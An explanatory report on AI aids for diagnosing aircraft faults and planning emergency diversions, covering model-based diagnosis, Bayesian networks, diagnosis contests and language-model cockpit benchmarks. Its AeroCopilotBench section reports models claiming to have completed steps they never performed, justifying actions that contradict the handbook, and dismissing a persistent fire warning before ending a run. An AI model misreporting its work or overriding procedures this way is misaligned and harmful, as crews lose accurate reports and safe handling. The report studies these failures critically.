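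Later symptoms can also help distinguish a failed component from a failed sensor. *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space* (Abbott, 1988) gives an example from Draphys, the program that did Faultfinder's diagnosis. The first symptom is an abnormal fan speed in an engine, so Draphys considers both a fan fault and a speed sensor fault. Then the speed of the high-pressure compressor becomes abnormal too. Draphys rules out the sensor fault because a damaged fan disrupts airflow to the compressor, but a broken sensor does not.

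### Reasoning from a model of the aircraft

Draphys belongs to a family of methods called model-based diagnosis. These methods start from a description of how a system's parts work and connect, and look for parts whose failure would explain the difference between the expected and actual readings. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) shows how this works on a small circuit. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, should each output 6. One adder, A1, adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and another, A2, adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should therefore output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

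1. If A1, M1 and M2 were all working, A1 would output 12. It doesn't, so at least one of them is faulty. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict.
2. The correct output of A2 gives a less obvious conflict. If A1 and M1 are working, M2 must be outputting 4, since 6 + 4 = 10. If M3 and A2 are also working, A2 should then output 4 + 6 = 10. It outputs 12, so A1, M1, M3 and A2 cannot all be working.
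3. A possible diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. The smallest sets that do so are A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2.
4. The best next step is to measure the output of M1. If it is 6, M1 is probably fine and suspicion falls on A1.

"Smallest" here means that no part can be left out, so the pairs count even though they are larger than the single faults. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) generalised the idea to any system that can be described in a suitable logic. Reiter defined a diagnosis as a set of parts that meets two conditions. The system description and the observations must be consistent with every part outside the set working normally, and no smaller subset may meet that first condition. Reiter proved that these diagnoses are exactly the smallest sets that share at least one member with every conflict. Greiner, Smith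 and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's published procedure for finding these sets could miss some diagnoses, and corrected it.

The same steps work on the faulty vane. For brevity, this example assumes that the first officer's instruments are right and that the wiring is simpler than on a real aircraft. Air data come from a pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that senses the pressure of the oncoming air, and a static port, a hole in the fuselage that senses the outside air pressure.

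| Symptom | Left-side parts that cannot all be working |
|---|---|
| Stick shaker on the captain's side only | Vane, stall-warning computer |
| Altitudes disagree | Vane, static port, air data computer |
| Airspeeds disagree | Vane, static port, air data computer, pitot probe |

The vane is in every row, so a vane fault can explain all three symptoms by itself. Without a vane fault, the stall-warning computer would have to be faulty, along with the static port or the air data computer. A system could give the pilot nearly the same reasoning, that the vane is the only single fault that explains all three symptoms.

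That conclusion depends on the table being complete. If the stall-warning computer also used airspeed from the air data computer, a failure of the air data computer or a blocked static port could explain everything too. Logic alone also doesn't separate likely explanations from far-fetched ones. In the circuit, for example, M2 and M3 remain a possible faulty pair, even though M2 would have to be 2 too low and M3 exactly 2 too high.

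The method does not need a list of the ways a part can fail, so it can locate a fault that nobody has seen before, provided the part is in the model. It also handles several faults at once, although the number of possible combinations grows quickly. De Kleer and Williams excluded intermittent faults, such as a loose connector, because their method assumed that readings do not change once taken.

### Eight accidents on a NASA computer

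Draphys first applied rules for known faults, which Abbott had compiled from interviews with pilots and engine designers and from real cases. It could then fall back on a model of two engines, the fuel system and the hydraulics, with about 40 components and 100 links. Draphys simulated how a failure in each component would spread and kept the components that could account for all the symptoms.

Some links in the model were physical. A fan has no role in the hydraulic system, but a broken fan blade can cut a hydraulic line nearby. With both functional and physical links, Draphys could trace engine and hydraulic symptoms to a single burst. The crew of Qantas 32 had to make such connections themselves.

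Abbott tested Draphys on eight engine failures from 1970 to 1981 that the NTSB had investigated, most of them accidents. The model found the right component in seven, while the rules found the right fault in only two. Every diagnosis took less than ten seconds. The case the model missed was Southern Airways flight 242, whose engines took in huge amounts of water in a thunderstorm. Draphys could identify only a component as the cause, not something that had entered the engine from outside.

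The rule for objects sucked into an engine described a case in which the engine kept running, so it did not fire when a DC-10 hit a flock of gulls at New York and the engine broke up almost at once. There was no rule for a fan failure, and in both accidents where a fan failed, the rules diagnosed a broken turbine blade, which has similar symptoms.

The seven successes are less impressive than they sound. Abbott had used four of the eight cases to design Draphys. A colleague had to reconstruct the symptoms from accident reports, which often recorded only what the crew had noticed. Draphys could not rank its answers, and Abbott counted a case as a success if the right component was among them. In two cases it listed all four main sections of the engine, so a crew would have learned little more than which engine had failed.

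Still, the model gave useful warning in at least one case. On Eastern Air Lines flight 935, a compressor speed became abnormal, then returned to normal when the pilot reduced thrust, but the engine later disintegrated. Given the same symptoms, Draphys pointed to the compressor before the engine failed.

### Weighing the possibilities

A system needs probabilities to rank its answers. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each fault has a prior, which is its probability before the symptoms appear, and each symptom has a likelihood, which is how often it would appear if a given fault were present. The system multiplies each fault's prior by the likelihoods of the observed symptoms, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

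In the following table, all the priors and likelihoods are invented. The priors assume that exactly one of the four things has happened.

| Fault | Prior | Left-only stick shaker | Airspeeds disagree | Altitudes disagree | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1512 | 85% |
| Left pitot probe | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.0057 | 3% |
| Left air data computer | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0210 | 12% |
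| Real stall | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | Under 0.1% |

The pitot probe starts out as the most likely fault, but the stick shaker changes that because its activation is 18 times as likely with a bad vane as with a bad pitot probe. The airspeed disagreement is slightly more likely with a bad probe, and the altitude disagreement is a little over twice as likely with a bad vane. If a pilot asks why the system chose the vane over the pitot probe, it can use these ratios to answer that the stick shaker made most of the difference.

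The results depend on the estimates. For example, the 0.5 in the air data computer's row assumes its bad data would often set off the stick shaker, even though a different computer drives the shaker. If that figure were 0.1, the probability of a computer fault would fall from 12% to about 3%, and the probability of a bad vane would rise to 94%. The table also leaves out one reading the system has, the difference between the two vanes. If a difference this large has a likelihood of 0.95 with a bad vane, 0.02 with a bad pitot probe and 0.05 in the other two cases, including it would raise the probability of a bad vane above 99%.

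Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the symptoms are independent once the fault is known. That is doubtful here, because the same computer uses the vane's angle to correct both airspeed and altitude. If one reading is badly wrong, the other probably is too, so the calculation counts some of the evidence twice. In the extreme case, the altitude disagreement adds no evidence beyond the airspeed disagreement. Leaving it out lowers the probability of a vane fault from 85% to 80%, which would not change what the crew should do.

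The more dangerous error is in the last row. The calculation treats the three symptoms as independent in a real stall, each with a 1 in 20 chance, so all three would appear together in only 1 real stall in 8,000. But a stall with the aircraft slipping sideways might disturb all the sensors on one side. If the three symptoms appeared together in 1 stall in 20, the probability of a real stall would be about 5%, nearly 400 times the original result. A crew that ignored the stick shaker would then be taking a much bigger risk than the system had reported.

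A Bayesian network can avoid this by including the shared cause, here the sideways airflow, as its own entry with links to all three symptoms. But designers have to think of that cause first, and they have to think of the faults too. A blocked static port is missing from the table, so it gets a probability of zero however well it fits the symptoms. An entry for "some other fault" would help, but someone would have to guess its likelihoods.

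ProADAPT, a Bayesian network, was the only program that detected the frozen voltage sensor on ADAPT. Its designers had converted the network beforehand into a fixed series of additions and multiplications, so it ran quickly. *The ProADAPT System in the 2009 Diagnostic Challenge Competition* (Ricks and Mengshoel, 2009) reports over 96% accuracy and a mean diagnosis time of under a second. Kurtoglu and colleagues found similar accuracy in detecting faults on the reduced system, but ProADAPT took four seconds on average to settle on a diagnosis. The shorter time probably covers only the calculation, not the wait for enough evidence.

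### Learning from recorded faults

A classifier is a model that learns from examples to assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories. For diagnosis, the categories are the faults that engineers have labelled in the training recordings. In flight, the classifier gives each of these faults a score. Because it learns from the recordings, nobody has to write down how the aircraft works.

The recordings are hard to get. A fleet that flies a million hours a year would produce only ten examples a year of a fault that occurs once per 100,000 hours. Engineers can generate more in a simulator, but the classifier may then learn quirks of the simulator that are absent from real aircraft. The classifier also has no category for a fault that was missing from its training data. It will usually assign such a fault to the most similar known category, much as the rules in Draphys misdiagnosed fan failures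 as turbine failures, and a high score does not rule out this mistake.

A classifier outputs scores without reasons, so it needs a separate explanation method, and someone has to check that the explanation is faithful. The same is true of large language models, which can suggest a diagnosis from a written description of the symptoms.

| Method | Reasons it can give | Unseen faults | Several faults at once | What it takes to build |
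|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based diagnosis | Which parts cannot all be working, given the readings | Can locate the part if it is in the model | Yes, but the combinations multiply | An accurate model of the parts and their links |
| Bayesian network | How far each symptom favours one fault over another | Only through a catch-all entry | Yes, if each fault has its own entry | A map of causes, plus many probabilities |
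| Trained classifier | None without a separate method | Tends to pick the most similar known fault | Only with suitable training examples or a separate output for each fault | Many labelled recordings of faults |

The methods work well together. A learned detector could flag something unusual, a model of the aircraft could list the parts that might explain it, and a Bayesian network could rank them. The crew would then get reasons from the steps that can supply them. The weak point would be the detector, because the other two steps would never run on a fault it missed.

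### What the diagnosis contests found

Kurtoglu and colleagues ran six diagnostic programs on the full ADAPT system, which had 173 components and up to three faults at once. None was best on most measures, so the tests do not settle which method is best. HyDE raised no false alarms but missed 30% of the faulty runs. A program from Stanford missed only 5%, but its false-positive rate was 33%. ProADAPT had the best detection accuracy, at 88%, compared with 97% on the reduced system.

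Naming the fault was much harder than detecting one. The organisers counted an error for every component whose condition a program got wrong. A program that never reported anything would have made 130 errors. ProADAPT made 76, the fewest of the six, and a program called Wizards of Oz made 159. Many of these errors came from confusing a stuck sensor with one that read consistently too high or too low. This distinction matters less to a crew than it did in the scoring, since they should distrust the sensor either way. Fault Buster, which used a neural network, labelled faults in a way that the scoring software could not match, so its score is weak evidence of how well classifiers work.

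The organisers later changed the scoring to reflect the decisions that a diagnosis supports. *Third International Diagnostic Competition* (Poll, de Kleer and colleagues, 2011) describes the 2011 contest, in which programs had to decide whether an unmanned aircraft with an electrical fault should abort its mission. The penalty was 25 points for an unnecessary abort and 125 for continuing when the aircraft should have aborted. With these penalties, a program should abort whenever the chance that an abort is necessary exceeds one in six, even if the diagnosis that would justify aborting is probably wrong.

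The winner, a model-based program called QED, scored 50 points over 227 runs, compared with 3,275 for a program that always aborted. It made two unnecessary aborts and never missed a necessary one. This is an excellent result, although more than two-thirds of the runs came from the previous year's contest, so the entrants had been able to practise on them. But QED was slow, taking 10 seconds on average to detect a fault and 124 seconds to identify it, partly because some faults developed gradually or came and went. Two minutes would have been a substantial part of Lion Air 610's eleven-minute flight.

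These programs are at least fifteen years old, and current learned models might well do better. The contests continue in other areas of engineering. DXC'25's *Welcome to the DX2025 Benchmarks homepage* (2025) presents three new benchmarks, which each require entrants to build a diagnosis system. Even a better program, however, cannot distinguish two faults that produce identical readings. The 2011 system had four such pairs, including a failed fan and a relay that had stopped supplying the fan with power.

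### How deep a root cause has to go

Those pairs did no harm in the 2011 contest, because both faults in each pair called for the same action. A crew likewise needs a diagnosis only detailed enough to choose between actions. Pilots Abbott interviewed described default responses for faults they could not fully identify. If they knew an engine's compressor had failed but not how, they would shut the engine down, whereas if they knew the problem was just an eroded blade, they might only reduce thrust. Knowing about the blade is therefore useful, but a crew that doesn't know still has a safe option.

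Abbott applied the same principle to the model. A component was included if knowing that it had failed would change the response, if the sensors could distinguish it from its neighbours, or if including it helped to trace how a fault spread. Draphys did not represent individual fan blades, because it makes no difference to a pilot which blade has broken.

Naming the failed component sometimes gives the crew more detail than it needs. In 1970, a turbine blade failed in one engine of a United Airlines 737 as it took off from Philadelphia. The other engine was working, but the captain thought both were failing and put the aircraft back down on the runway, and it ran off the end. Abbott notes that knowing which engine had failed was crucial, but that the broken blade might not have mattered to the crew until after landing.

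In some ways, a diagnosis made in flight has to cover more than a diagnosis made in a hangar. If an engine fails, the electrical generator it drives stops too. A mechanic can ignore the generator because nothing is wrong with it, but the crew has to make up for the lost power. Abbott therefore included in each in-flight diagnosis the cause, the components it had affected, and the path by which the fault had spread.

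On the imaginary airliner, how specific the diagnosis should be depends on the decision the crew is making. To choose which instruments to fly by, they hardly need to know which part has failed. They would use the first officer's instruments whether the fault was in the left vane, pitot probe or air data computer, and these three faults account for more than 99.9% of the probability in the table. The only urgent distinction is between these faults and a real stall, in which the crew would have to lower the nose at once. The independence assumption was also most misleading here, so the system should check other evidence, such as the right vane, before telling the crew to disregard the stick shaker.

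Once the aircraft is under control, the crew needs to know whether the fault is in a vane or a pitot probe. A bad vane also affects the stall warning and any automatic trim that uses its signal, while a blocked pitot probe might leave both working. Knowing what is wrong with the vane would not help the crew, but the engineer who meets the aircraft needs to know whether it is bent, its wiring is damaged or its sensor is out of adjustment, because each requires a different repair. The system can save readings that would help the engineer find out, without showing them to the pilots.

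## Working out the consequences for the rest of the flight

Once the crew of the imaginary airliner knows that the left vane is bad, it has to work out how the fault will affect the rest of the flight. The consequences can include lost functions, a shorter range and a longer landing distance. Some appear only much later, such as those of damaged brakes, which don't affect the aircraft until it touches down.

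Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz describe the consequences of two faults on an Airbus A320 in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (2025), a study by the German Aerospace Centre (DLR). The table lists these alongside the consequences of the faulty vane.

| Fault | In cruise | On approach | On landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed rudder | Other systems unaffected | Strong crosswinds rule out some runways | Crosswind limit of 15 knots |
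| Fluid lost from one of three hydraulic systems | Aircraft still manoeuvrable | Landing gear extends but will not retract; no automatic landing in the lowest visibility | No nosewheel steering or automatic brakes; one thrust reverser lost |
| Left vane reads too high | Captain's airspeed and altitude unreliable | Stick shaker may continue | Little change if the crew flies the right speed |

One consequence can lead to another. If the crew with the hydraulic fault lowers the gear and then abandons the landing, it has to fly on with the gear down, which burns much more fuel, so Paul and colleagues point out that choosing an airport commits this crew to a region. The faulty vane could also shorten the range. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, aircraft fly so close together vertically that each normally needs two independent altitude measurements. If the imaginary airliner can trust only one, it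 might have to cruise lower, where it would burn more fuel over the same distance.

### Tracing what depends on the failed part

A system can find the lost functions using a dependency model, a map of which components supply others with power, data or commands. NASA built one for its Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), a tool for spacecraft crews and flight controllers. Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues explain the method in *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*. A search starts at the failed component, follows the links outward, and lists every component that has lost something it needs. Engineers add rules for components that can do without the missing supply. The search also accounts for switch positions, because a component running on its backup supply no longer depends on the main one.

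ACAWS distinguishes failed components from impacted ones. A burnt-out bulb has failed, whereas a bulb in a power cut is only impacted and will light again when the power returns. The crew need to know the difference because they may be able to restore an impacted function.

If several diagnoses are possible, ACAWS runs the search for each one and compares the resulting lists of affected components. A component on every list is affected whichever diagnosis is right, and the rest are only possibly affected. In *Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work*, McCann, Spirkovska and Smith describe a case where either of two power converters could explain the alarms. ACAWS suggests switching on a spotlight that only one of them powers. If the spotlight stays dark, that converter is the faulty one.

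On the imaginary airliner, the captain's airspeed would be on the lists for the left vane, the pitot probe and the air data computer. The automatic trim would be only on the vane's list, so the crew should treat the trim as suspect until they know more.

A fault can also leave a component without a backup while everything still works, and a list of lost functions would not show this. ACAWS marks these components, which helps flight controllers look for the "next worst failure", the additional fault that would do the most harm. For the crew of the imaginary airliner, this might be a fault in the right vane, which would corrupt the instruments they now rely on.

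NASA tested ACAWS three times in 2011 and 2012 in a ground-based habitat. In the first test, three flight controllers rated its effect on their workload very favourably. In the last test, four people lived in the habitat for ten days while researchers simulated failures in its power supply. These tests suggest that the approach is practical, but the model covered only part of one power system, and the researchers chose the failures in advance. An airliner would need a much larger model, and if a link were missing from it, the system would leave out a consequence without any sign of error.

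### Calculating whether the aircraft can stop

A dependency model can show that the brakes have lost pressure, but the system needs a performance calculation to determine whether the runway is long enough. Kornstaedt and Lignee of Airbus describe a standard method in *Operational Landing Distances* (2010). The method adds the distance the aircraft covers in the seven seconds before touchdown to its braking distance on a runway in the reported condition. Crews normally add a 15% margin. A failure that affects landing increases the distance further.

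The vane fault would hardly affect stopping distance, so suppose instead that the airliner has a hydraulic fault. All the figures in this example are invented. The system assigns an 80% probability to a fault that disables some of the spoilers, which are wing panels that help to slow the aircraft, and 20% to a fault that also weakens the brakes. The reference landing distance, with everything working, is 1,500 m.

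| Diagnosis | Probability | Failure factor | Distance needed | With 15% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoilers only | 80% | 1.4 | 2,100 m | 2,415 m |
| Spoilers and brakes | 20% | 1.9 | 2,850 m | About 3,280 m |

If only the spoilers have failed, a runway of 2,800 m is comfortably long enough. If the brakes are weak too, the aircraft will run 50 m off the end. A system that reported only the likelier diagnosis would leave out a one-in-five chance of an overrun. Averaging the two cases doesn't help, because the average factor of 1.5 gives about 2,590 m with the margin, which also seems to fit.

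The system should therefore state the consequences of every diagnosis it has not ruled out. It can be brief when they all lead to the same choice. If a 3,500 m runway is nearby, the crew can use it without settling the diagnosis. If the only choice is between the 2,800 m runway and a much longer flight, it is worth checking the brake pressure first. If the system leaves out unlikely diagnoses to keep the message short, the cutoff should depend on how much harm each fault would do as well as on its probability.

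Even with weak brakes, the aircraft could stop on a 3,000 m runway, but with only 150 m to spare. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. Under the rules Kornstaedt and Lignee describe, the 15% margin does not apply after an in-flight failure that affects landing. The FAA's *Landing Performance Assessments at Time of Arrival* likewise advises that pilots in an emergency should know what the aircraft can actually do, without an added margin, when deciding whether to land immediately or stay in the air. A spare 150 m might be plenty with a fire on board, but it would be a needless risk if the aircraft had hours of fuel and could reach a longer runway. The system should show the distance and the margin separately so that the crew can judge.

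An overly conservative calculation can also cause trouble. The Qantas 32 crew's first attempt to calculate a landing distance gave no result. According to the ATSB's *Landing distance calculation at aircraft weights below the A380 maximum landing weight*, the software's method was overly conservative and could fail to produce a valid distance when several systems had failed. Airbus released an improved version in October 2011. A crew needs to know whether a missing result means that the aircraft can't stop on the runway or that the program can't handle the combination of failures.

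### Faults that change during the flight

Some faults get worse, so the system also has to predict how they will develop, which engineers call prognostics. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an aircraft has 6,000 kg of fuel, needs to land with 1,200 kg, and burns 2,400 kg an hour. It is also leaking between 1,000 and 3,000 kg an hour. It can stay in the air for 85 minutes at the lowest leak rate but only 53 at the highest. An airport 70 minutes away may or may not be within range, and a single estimate in the middle would not show this uncertainty.

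After ten minutes, a slow leak would have lost about 170 kg and a fast one 500 kg, so the system could narrow its forecast. But waiting would use up ten minutes of flying time, so the crew would probably do best to head for a nearer airport in the meantime.

A leak can also change how the aircraft handles. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an aircraft with a damaged left wing, which at first tends to roll left. As fuel drains from that wing, the wing gets lighter, and eventually the aircraft tends to roll right. The safer crosswind direction therefore depends on how long the aircraft takes to reach the runway.

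NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, the subject of that experiment, ranks runways for a damaged aircraft, but it assumes that the aircraft's limits are known and stay fixed. Meuleau and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume known limits for failed engines and control surfaces, whose effects engineers can work out in advance. That assumption is much less reasonable for arbitrary damage, such as that caused by the fragments that hit Qantas 32.

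The planner does make a crude allowance for further deterioration. In *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (2009), Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues assume that the aircraft has a 99% chance of surviving this risk over each nautical mile. Over *D* miles the chance is 0.99 to the power *D*, which is 82% for an airport 20 miles away and 37% for one 100 miles away. The effect is severe at 100 miles, although they describe it as a mild bias towards nearer airports. They call the 99% figure provisional and meant the numbers only for ranking, not for display to pilots. A system that showed pilots such a number would need much better evidence for it.

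### Trials of diversion aids

Many of these consequences bear on one decision, where to land. Three research groups have built aids for it and tried them with pilots.

NASA ran the most demanding trial. Five teams of airline pilots each spent two days in a full-motion simulator and flew 16 runs with damage to the tail or left wing. They had one of three aids: a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, a list ranked by risk, or the full planner, which also drew a route and accounted for weather along the way. The planner took less than six seconds to produce its list.

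In mild weather, the planner had no measurable benefit, because a large airport nearby was usually the right choice and pilots found it easily. In bad weather, it generally sped up decisions. In a few hard cases, pilots took more than 20 minutes with the simplest aid and four to five minutes with the planner. Surprisingly, the planner helped no more when the damage was severe. Meuleau and colleagues suspect this was because an automatic controller kept the damaged aircraft stable, which gave the pilots time to think.

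Several teams chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs for its length, although the planner had ranked it low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Almost all of them crashed. Crews that took the top-ranked option, a 7,000-foot runway with good visibility and a strong headwind, generally landed safely. This is partly because the planner's rule of thumb allows 40 feet of runway for each knot of ground speed, so a 30-knot headwind reduces the runway needed by 1,200 feet. The ranking alone did not persuade the teams that chose the longer runway. A short statement that they would probably lose control in the crosswind might have worked better.

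The pilots also tended to fly a long way in a badly damaged aircraft, apparently without considering that its condition might get worse. These findings are suggestive at best, because the study had only five teams, and they came to know the scenarios and were tired by the second afternoon.

*HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022) describes a rerouting assistant for airliners with a single pilot. Eight pilots tried it on a tablet in an A320 simulator at ENAC, France's civil aviation university. On a simulated flight from Málaga to Munich, they took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport after an engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds after a medical emergency. Bejarano and colleagues consider this quick, but they had no comparison group. Seven of the eight pilots said they would use the assistant in operations.

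The pilots' complaints are more informative than the times. They said the assistant showed too much data and left them to interpret it, and that it never challenged their reasoning as a second pilot would. After the engine failure, some passed over the top-ranked airport for one with a longer runway or a maintenance hangar. The assistant's neural networks were also limited in abnormal operations because they predicted the landing runway and route from records of past flights, mostly of healthy aircraft.

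DLR's alternate airport assistant comes closer to linking a fault with its consequences. When the user selects a failure, the assistant recalculates the stop margin, the runway left over after landing, at each airport. It colours unsuitable runways red and gives the reason when the user points to one. It then ranks the airports on stop margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast thunderclouds, giving each equal weight. The ranking method, TOPSIS, compares each airport with an imaginary one that has the best value on every measure and another that has the worst. A short flight can make up for a poor stop margin in the score, so the separate red marking is essential.

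Fourteen pilots with A320 experience worked through the jammed rudder and the hydraulic loss in online meetings. They rated most features favourably, and 11 rated the support favourably in the hydraulic scenario. They found bar charts comparing the airports less helpful. Thirteen felt the filters did not cover their airlines' needs, and suggested additions included maintenance and medical care. But the pilots could not operate the software themselves, had no aircraft to fly, and faced no urgent failure. Paul and colleagues did not measure decision times, so the study mainly shows what pilots want from such a tool, not whether it improves their decisions.

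### Consequences of the remedy

A remedy has consequences of its own. On the imaginary airliner, switching off the electric trim would stop the bad vane from pushing the nose down, but the pilots would then have to trim by hand. A useful message would describe both effects, preferably before the crew acts. EASA takes a similar view of actions by the AI system. For example, if the system can lower the landing gear, it should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes the aircraft's performance.

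Sometimes the remedy is to switch off the AI system, and EASA wants the crew to know which functions they will lose. Designers could include the AI system in the dependency model as a component and run the same search from it. The resulting list of losses might include the diagnosis, the fuel-leak forecast, and any tasks the system had taken over, such as the radio. Some losses are easy to overlook. For example, a landing distance that the system calculated earlier would still be in the crew's notes, but the system would no longer update it if the wind changed. Before shutting down, the system should give the crew its latest figures, with the time of each and the assumptions behind it, and list any unfinished tasks.

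An AI system that has failed suddenly or is producing bad output can't be relied on to explain which functions the crew has lost. The aircraft's ordinary alerting system or a checklist would have to list them, so designers need to prepare that list in advance.

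## Using language models in emergencies

The diagnostic methods described so far produce lists of suspect parts, probabilities and distances. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. It could turn these results into sentences for the crew, and could also take over more of the work.

| Job | What the model needs | How it can go wrong |
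|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault from flight data | Sensor readings in a form it can handle, and knowledge of how the aircraft works | It misjudges the numbers, or gives a fluent account of the wrong cause |
| Find and carry out the procedure | The handbook for that exact aircraft, and the current state of its systems | It skips steps, or follows general practice where the handbook differs |
| Put another system's diagnosis into words | A complete diagnosis from that system | It leaves out a doubt, changes a detail or adds advice |

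One product could diagnose the fault, choose the procedure and word the message, and the crew might not be able to tell which of these had gone wrong. The message "The left vane has failed, so switch off the electric trim" depends on all three, and it would be worded just as confidently if any of them were wrong.

### Diagnosing from flight data

Language models tend to handle text better than long series of numbers. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FlightLLM that works around this limitation. It uses the last 30 seconds of recorded data to explain hard landings, which the paper defines as touchdowns with a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g.

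1. A program extracts measurements such as the time from 20 feet to touchdown. It labels each one on a five-step scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", based on how it compares with other flights.
2. CatBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, predicts whether the landing was hard and gives a probability.
3. A search finds the most similar normal landing and the most similar hard landing on record.
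4. The language model receives all of this, with a description of what each measurement means. It gives its own verdict, its reasons, and what would have changed the outcome.

The version using a DeepSeek model was 81.6% accurate on a set of 704 A320 flights, 282 of which had hard landings. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 141 flights, in which this version detected 36 of 56 hard landings and raised six false alarms. The best alternative, a neural network designed for this task, classified two fewer flights correctly. Accuracy fell to between 74% and 77% when Xu and colleagues removed the word labels, the CatBoost prediction or the similar flights. But they do not report how CatBoost performs alone, so the language model may have added little to the classifier's accuracy.

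Hard landings were also far more common in this set than in service, where Xu and colleagues found only 282 in 37,929 flights. If hard landings were that rare and the system's error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of the landings it classified as hard would actually be hard.

Xu and colleagues checked the explanations in detail for one landing, which the system had classified correctly. The language model's explanation cited the aircraft's descent through the last 20 feet in only 2.25 seconds. It gave the probable cause as the pilot raising the nose too late and then too abruptly, with wind as a lesser factor. The explanation is sensible and the recorded curves supported it, but one correct case is little evidence of what the model would write after a wrong verdict. The study also concerns how a pilot flew rather than which part broke, and its intended readers are safety specialists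 working after the flight. Newer language models might do better, since one of the three tested was GPT-3.5, from 2022.

### Carrying out a procedure from memory

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work through emergencies in a simulated cockpit. It covers two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44. The model acts as pilot monitoring, reading instruments and setting switches through software commands, while an imaginary captain flies. The simulation treats a fire as out or an engine as running only after the model has made the right settings, in the right order where order matters.

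The 73 tasks include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend. They come with 259 safety constraints drawn from the two aircraft's handbooks. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal without breaking a constraint, and putting a switch back later does not cancel a violation. The models had to rely on their training because Yuan and colleagues gave them no handbook text or checklists.

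Twelve models attempted each task three times, for 2,628 runs in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of runs, and the weakest model succeeded in 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three runs on 53% of tasks. If its failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, that figure would have been about 38%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. For example, it handled the Cessna's engine fire correctly in all six runs but the Piper's in only one of twelve. Nine of the twelve models never correctly handled an electrical fire in the Cessna.

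Two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs met all the critical goals, such as restoring engine power, but left other steps undone. Almost all the rest missed a critical goal, while 20 runs completed everything but broke a safety constraint. An unfinished step is usually less serious than an engine that never restarts, but it may be harder to notice. Some models also reported completing steps they had not carried out, which would give a captain no reason to check.

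The models often omitted steps they were evidently able to perform. For ten of the twelve models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones that the same model had performed in another run of the same task. A simple program that ticked off each checklist step could catch many of these omissions.

Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.6-sol, the best model Yuan and colleagues tested, so the best score today would probably be higher. But a higher score would still not show whether a model can explain a fault to a pilot. In the benchmark, the captain gives one instruction at the start and then stays silent, and the model is told to act without asking the captain clarifying questions. The score does not depend on whether the model tells the captain what has failed, why, or what the failure means for the rest of the flight.

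### Plausible reasons for the wrong action

Yuan and colleagues also read 557 failed runs by four models that showed their reasoning. Inconsistency was the most common problem, affecting 54% of these runs. In 39%, the model justified an action that contradicted the handbook. Each reason in this table appeared in runs by at least three of the four models.

| Situation | Handbook | What the models did | Their reason |
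|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fire, Piper | Open the engine's cowl flap, a panel that controls cooling air | Closed it | Less air would starve the fire |
| Electrical fire, Cessna | Keep the cabin vents closed until the fire is out | Opened them | Fresh air would clear the smoke |
| After that fire, if the flight needs power | Restore the listed electrical and cabin systems | Left some of them off | Keeping them off was safer |
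| High voltage, Cessna | Switch off the first of two avionics circuits | Left it on | The crew needed radios and navigation |
| Propeller turning too fast, Piper | Reduce power and airspeed, and keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The propeller's speed control had failed |

These reasons would probably persuade many people who had not read the handbook. In one run, DeepSeek's model left the Cessna's standby battery on during an electrical fire because it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation", so the simulated fire kept burning. The model checked the warnings five more times, and the fire warning was still on each time. It concluded that the warning might just stay lit until someone reset it, then opened the vents, restored the power and ended the run.

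Errors of this kind seem to persist as models improve. About a quarter of the individual failures by the weakest of the four models came with a stated reason, compared with about half of those by the strongest, mainly because the strongest model made far fewer unexplained mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 tasks from the scenarios in the table, but in 80% of runs on 20 other tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models.

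Comparing a model's action with the handbook would therefore catch these errors. Asking the model to justify the action would be a poor check, because the justification is where it goes wrong. General knowledge of aviation is also a poor guide to how a model will perform in an emergency. On a separate multiple-choice test, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored about as well as DeepSeek's model, but it succeeded in fewer than half as many emergency runs.

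### Supplying the manuals

The obvious remedy is to give the model the handbook through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with live flight data, weather and aircraft documents in a flight simulator. The *LeRAAT* code page from their laboratory, SISL, describes an A320 version that builds its prompts from flight data and ECAM messages. The aircraft's alerting system thus supplies some of the facts, but the language model still has to work out what they mean together.

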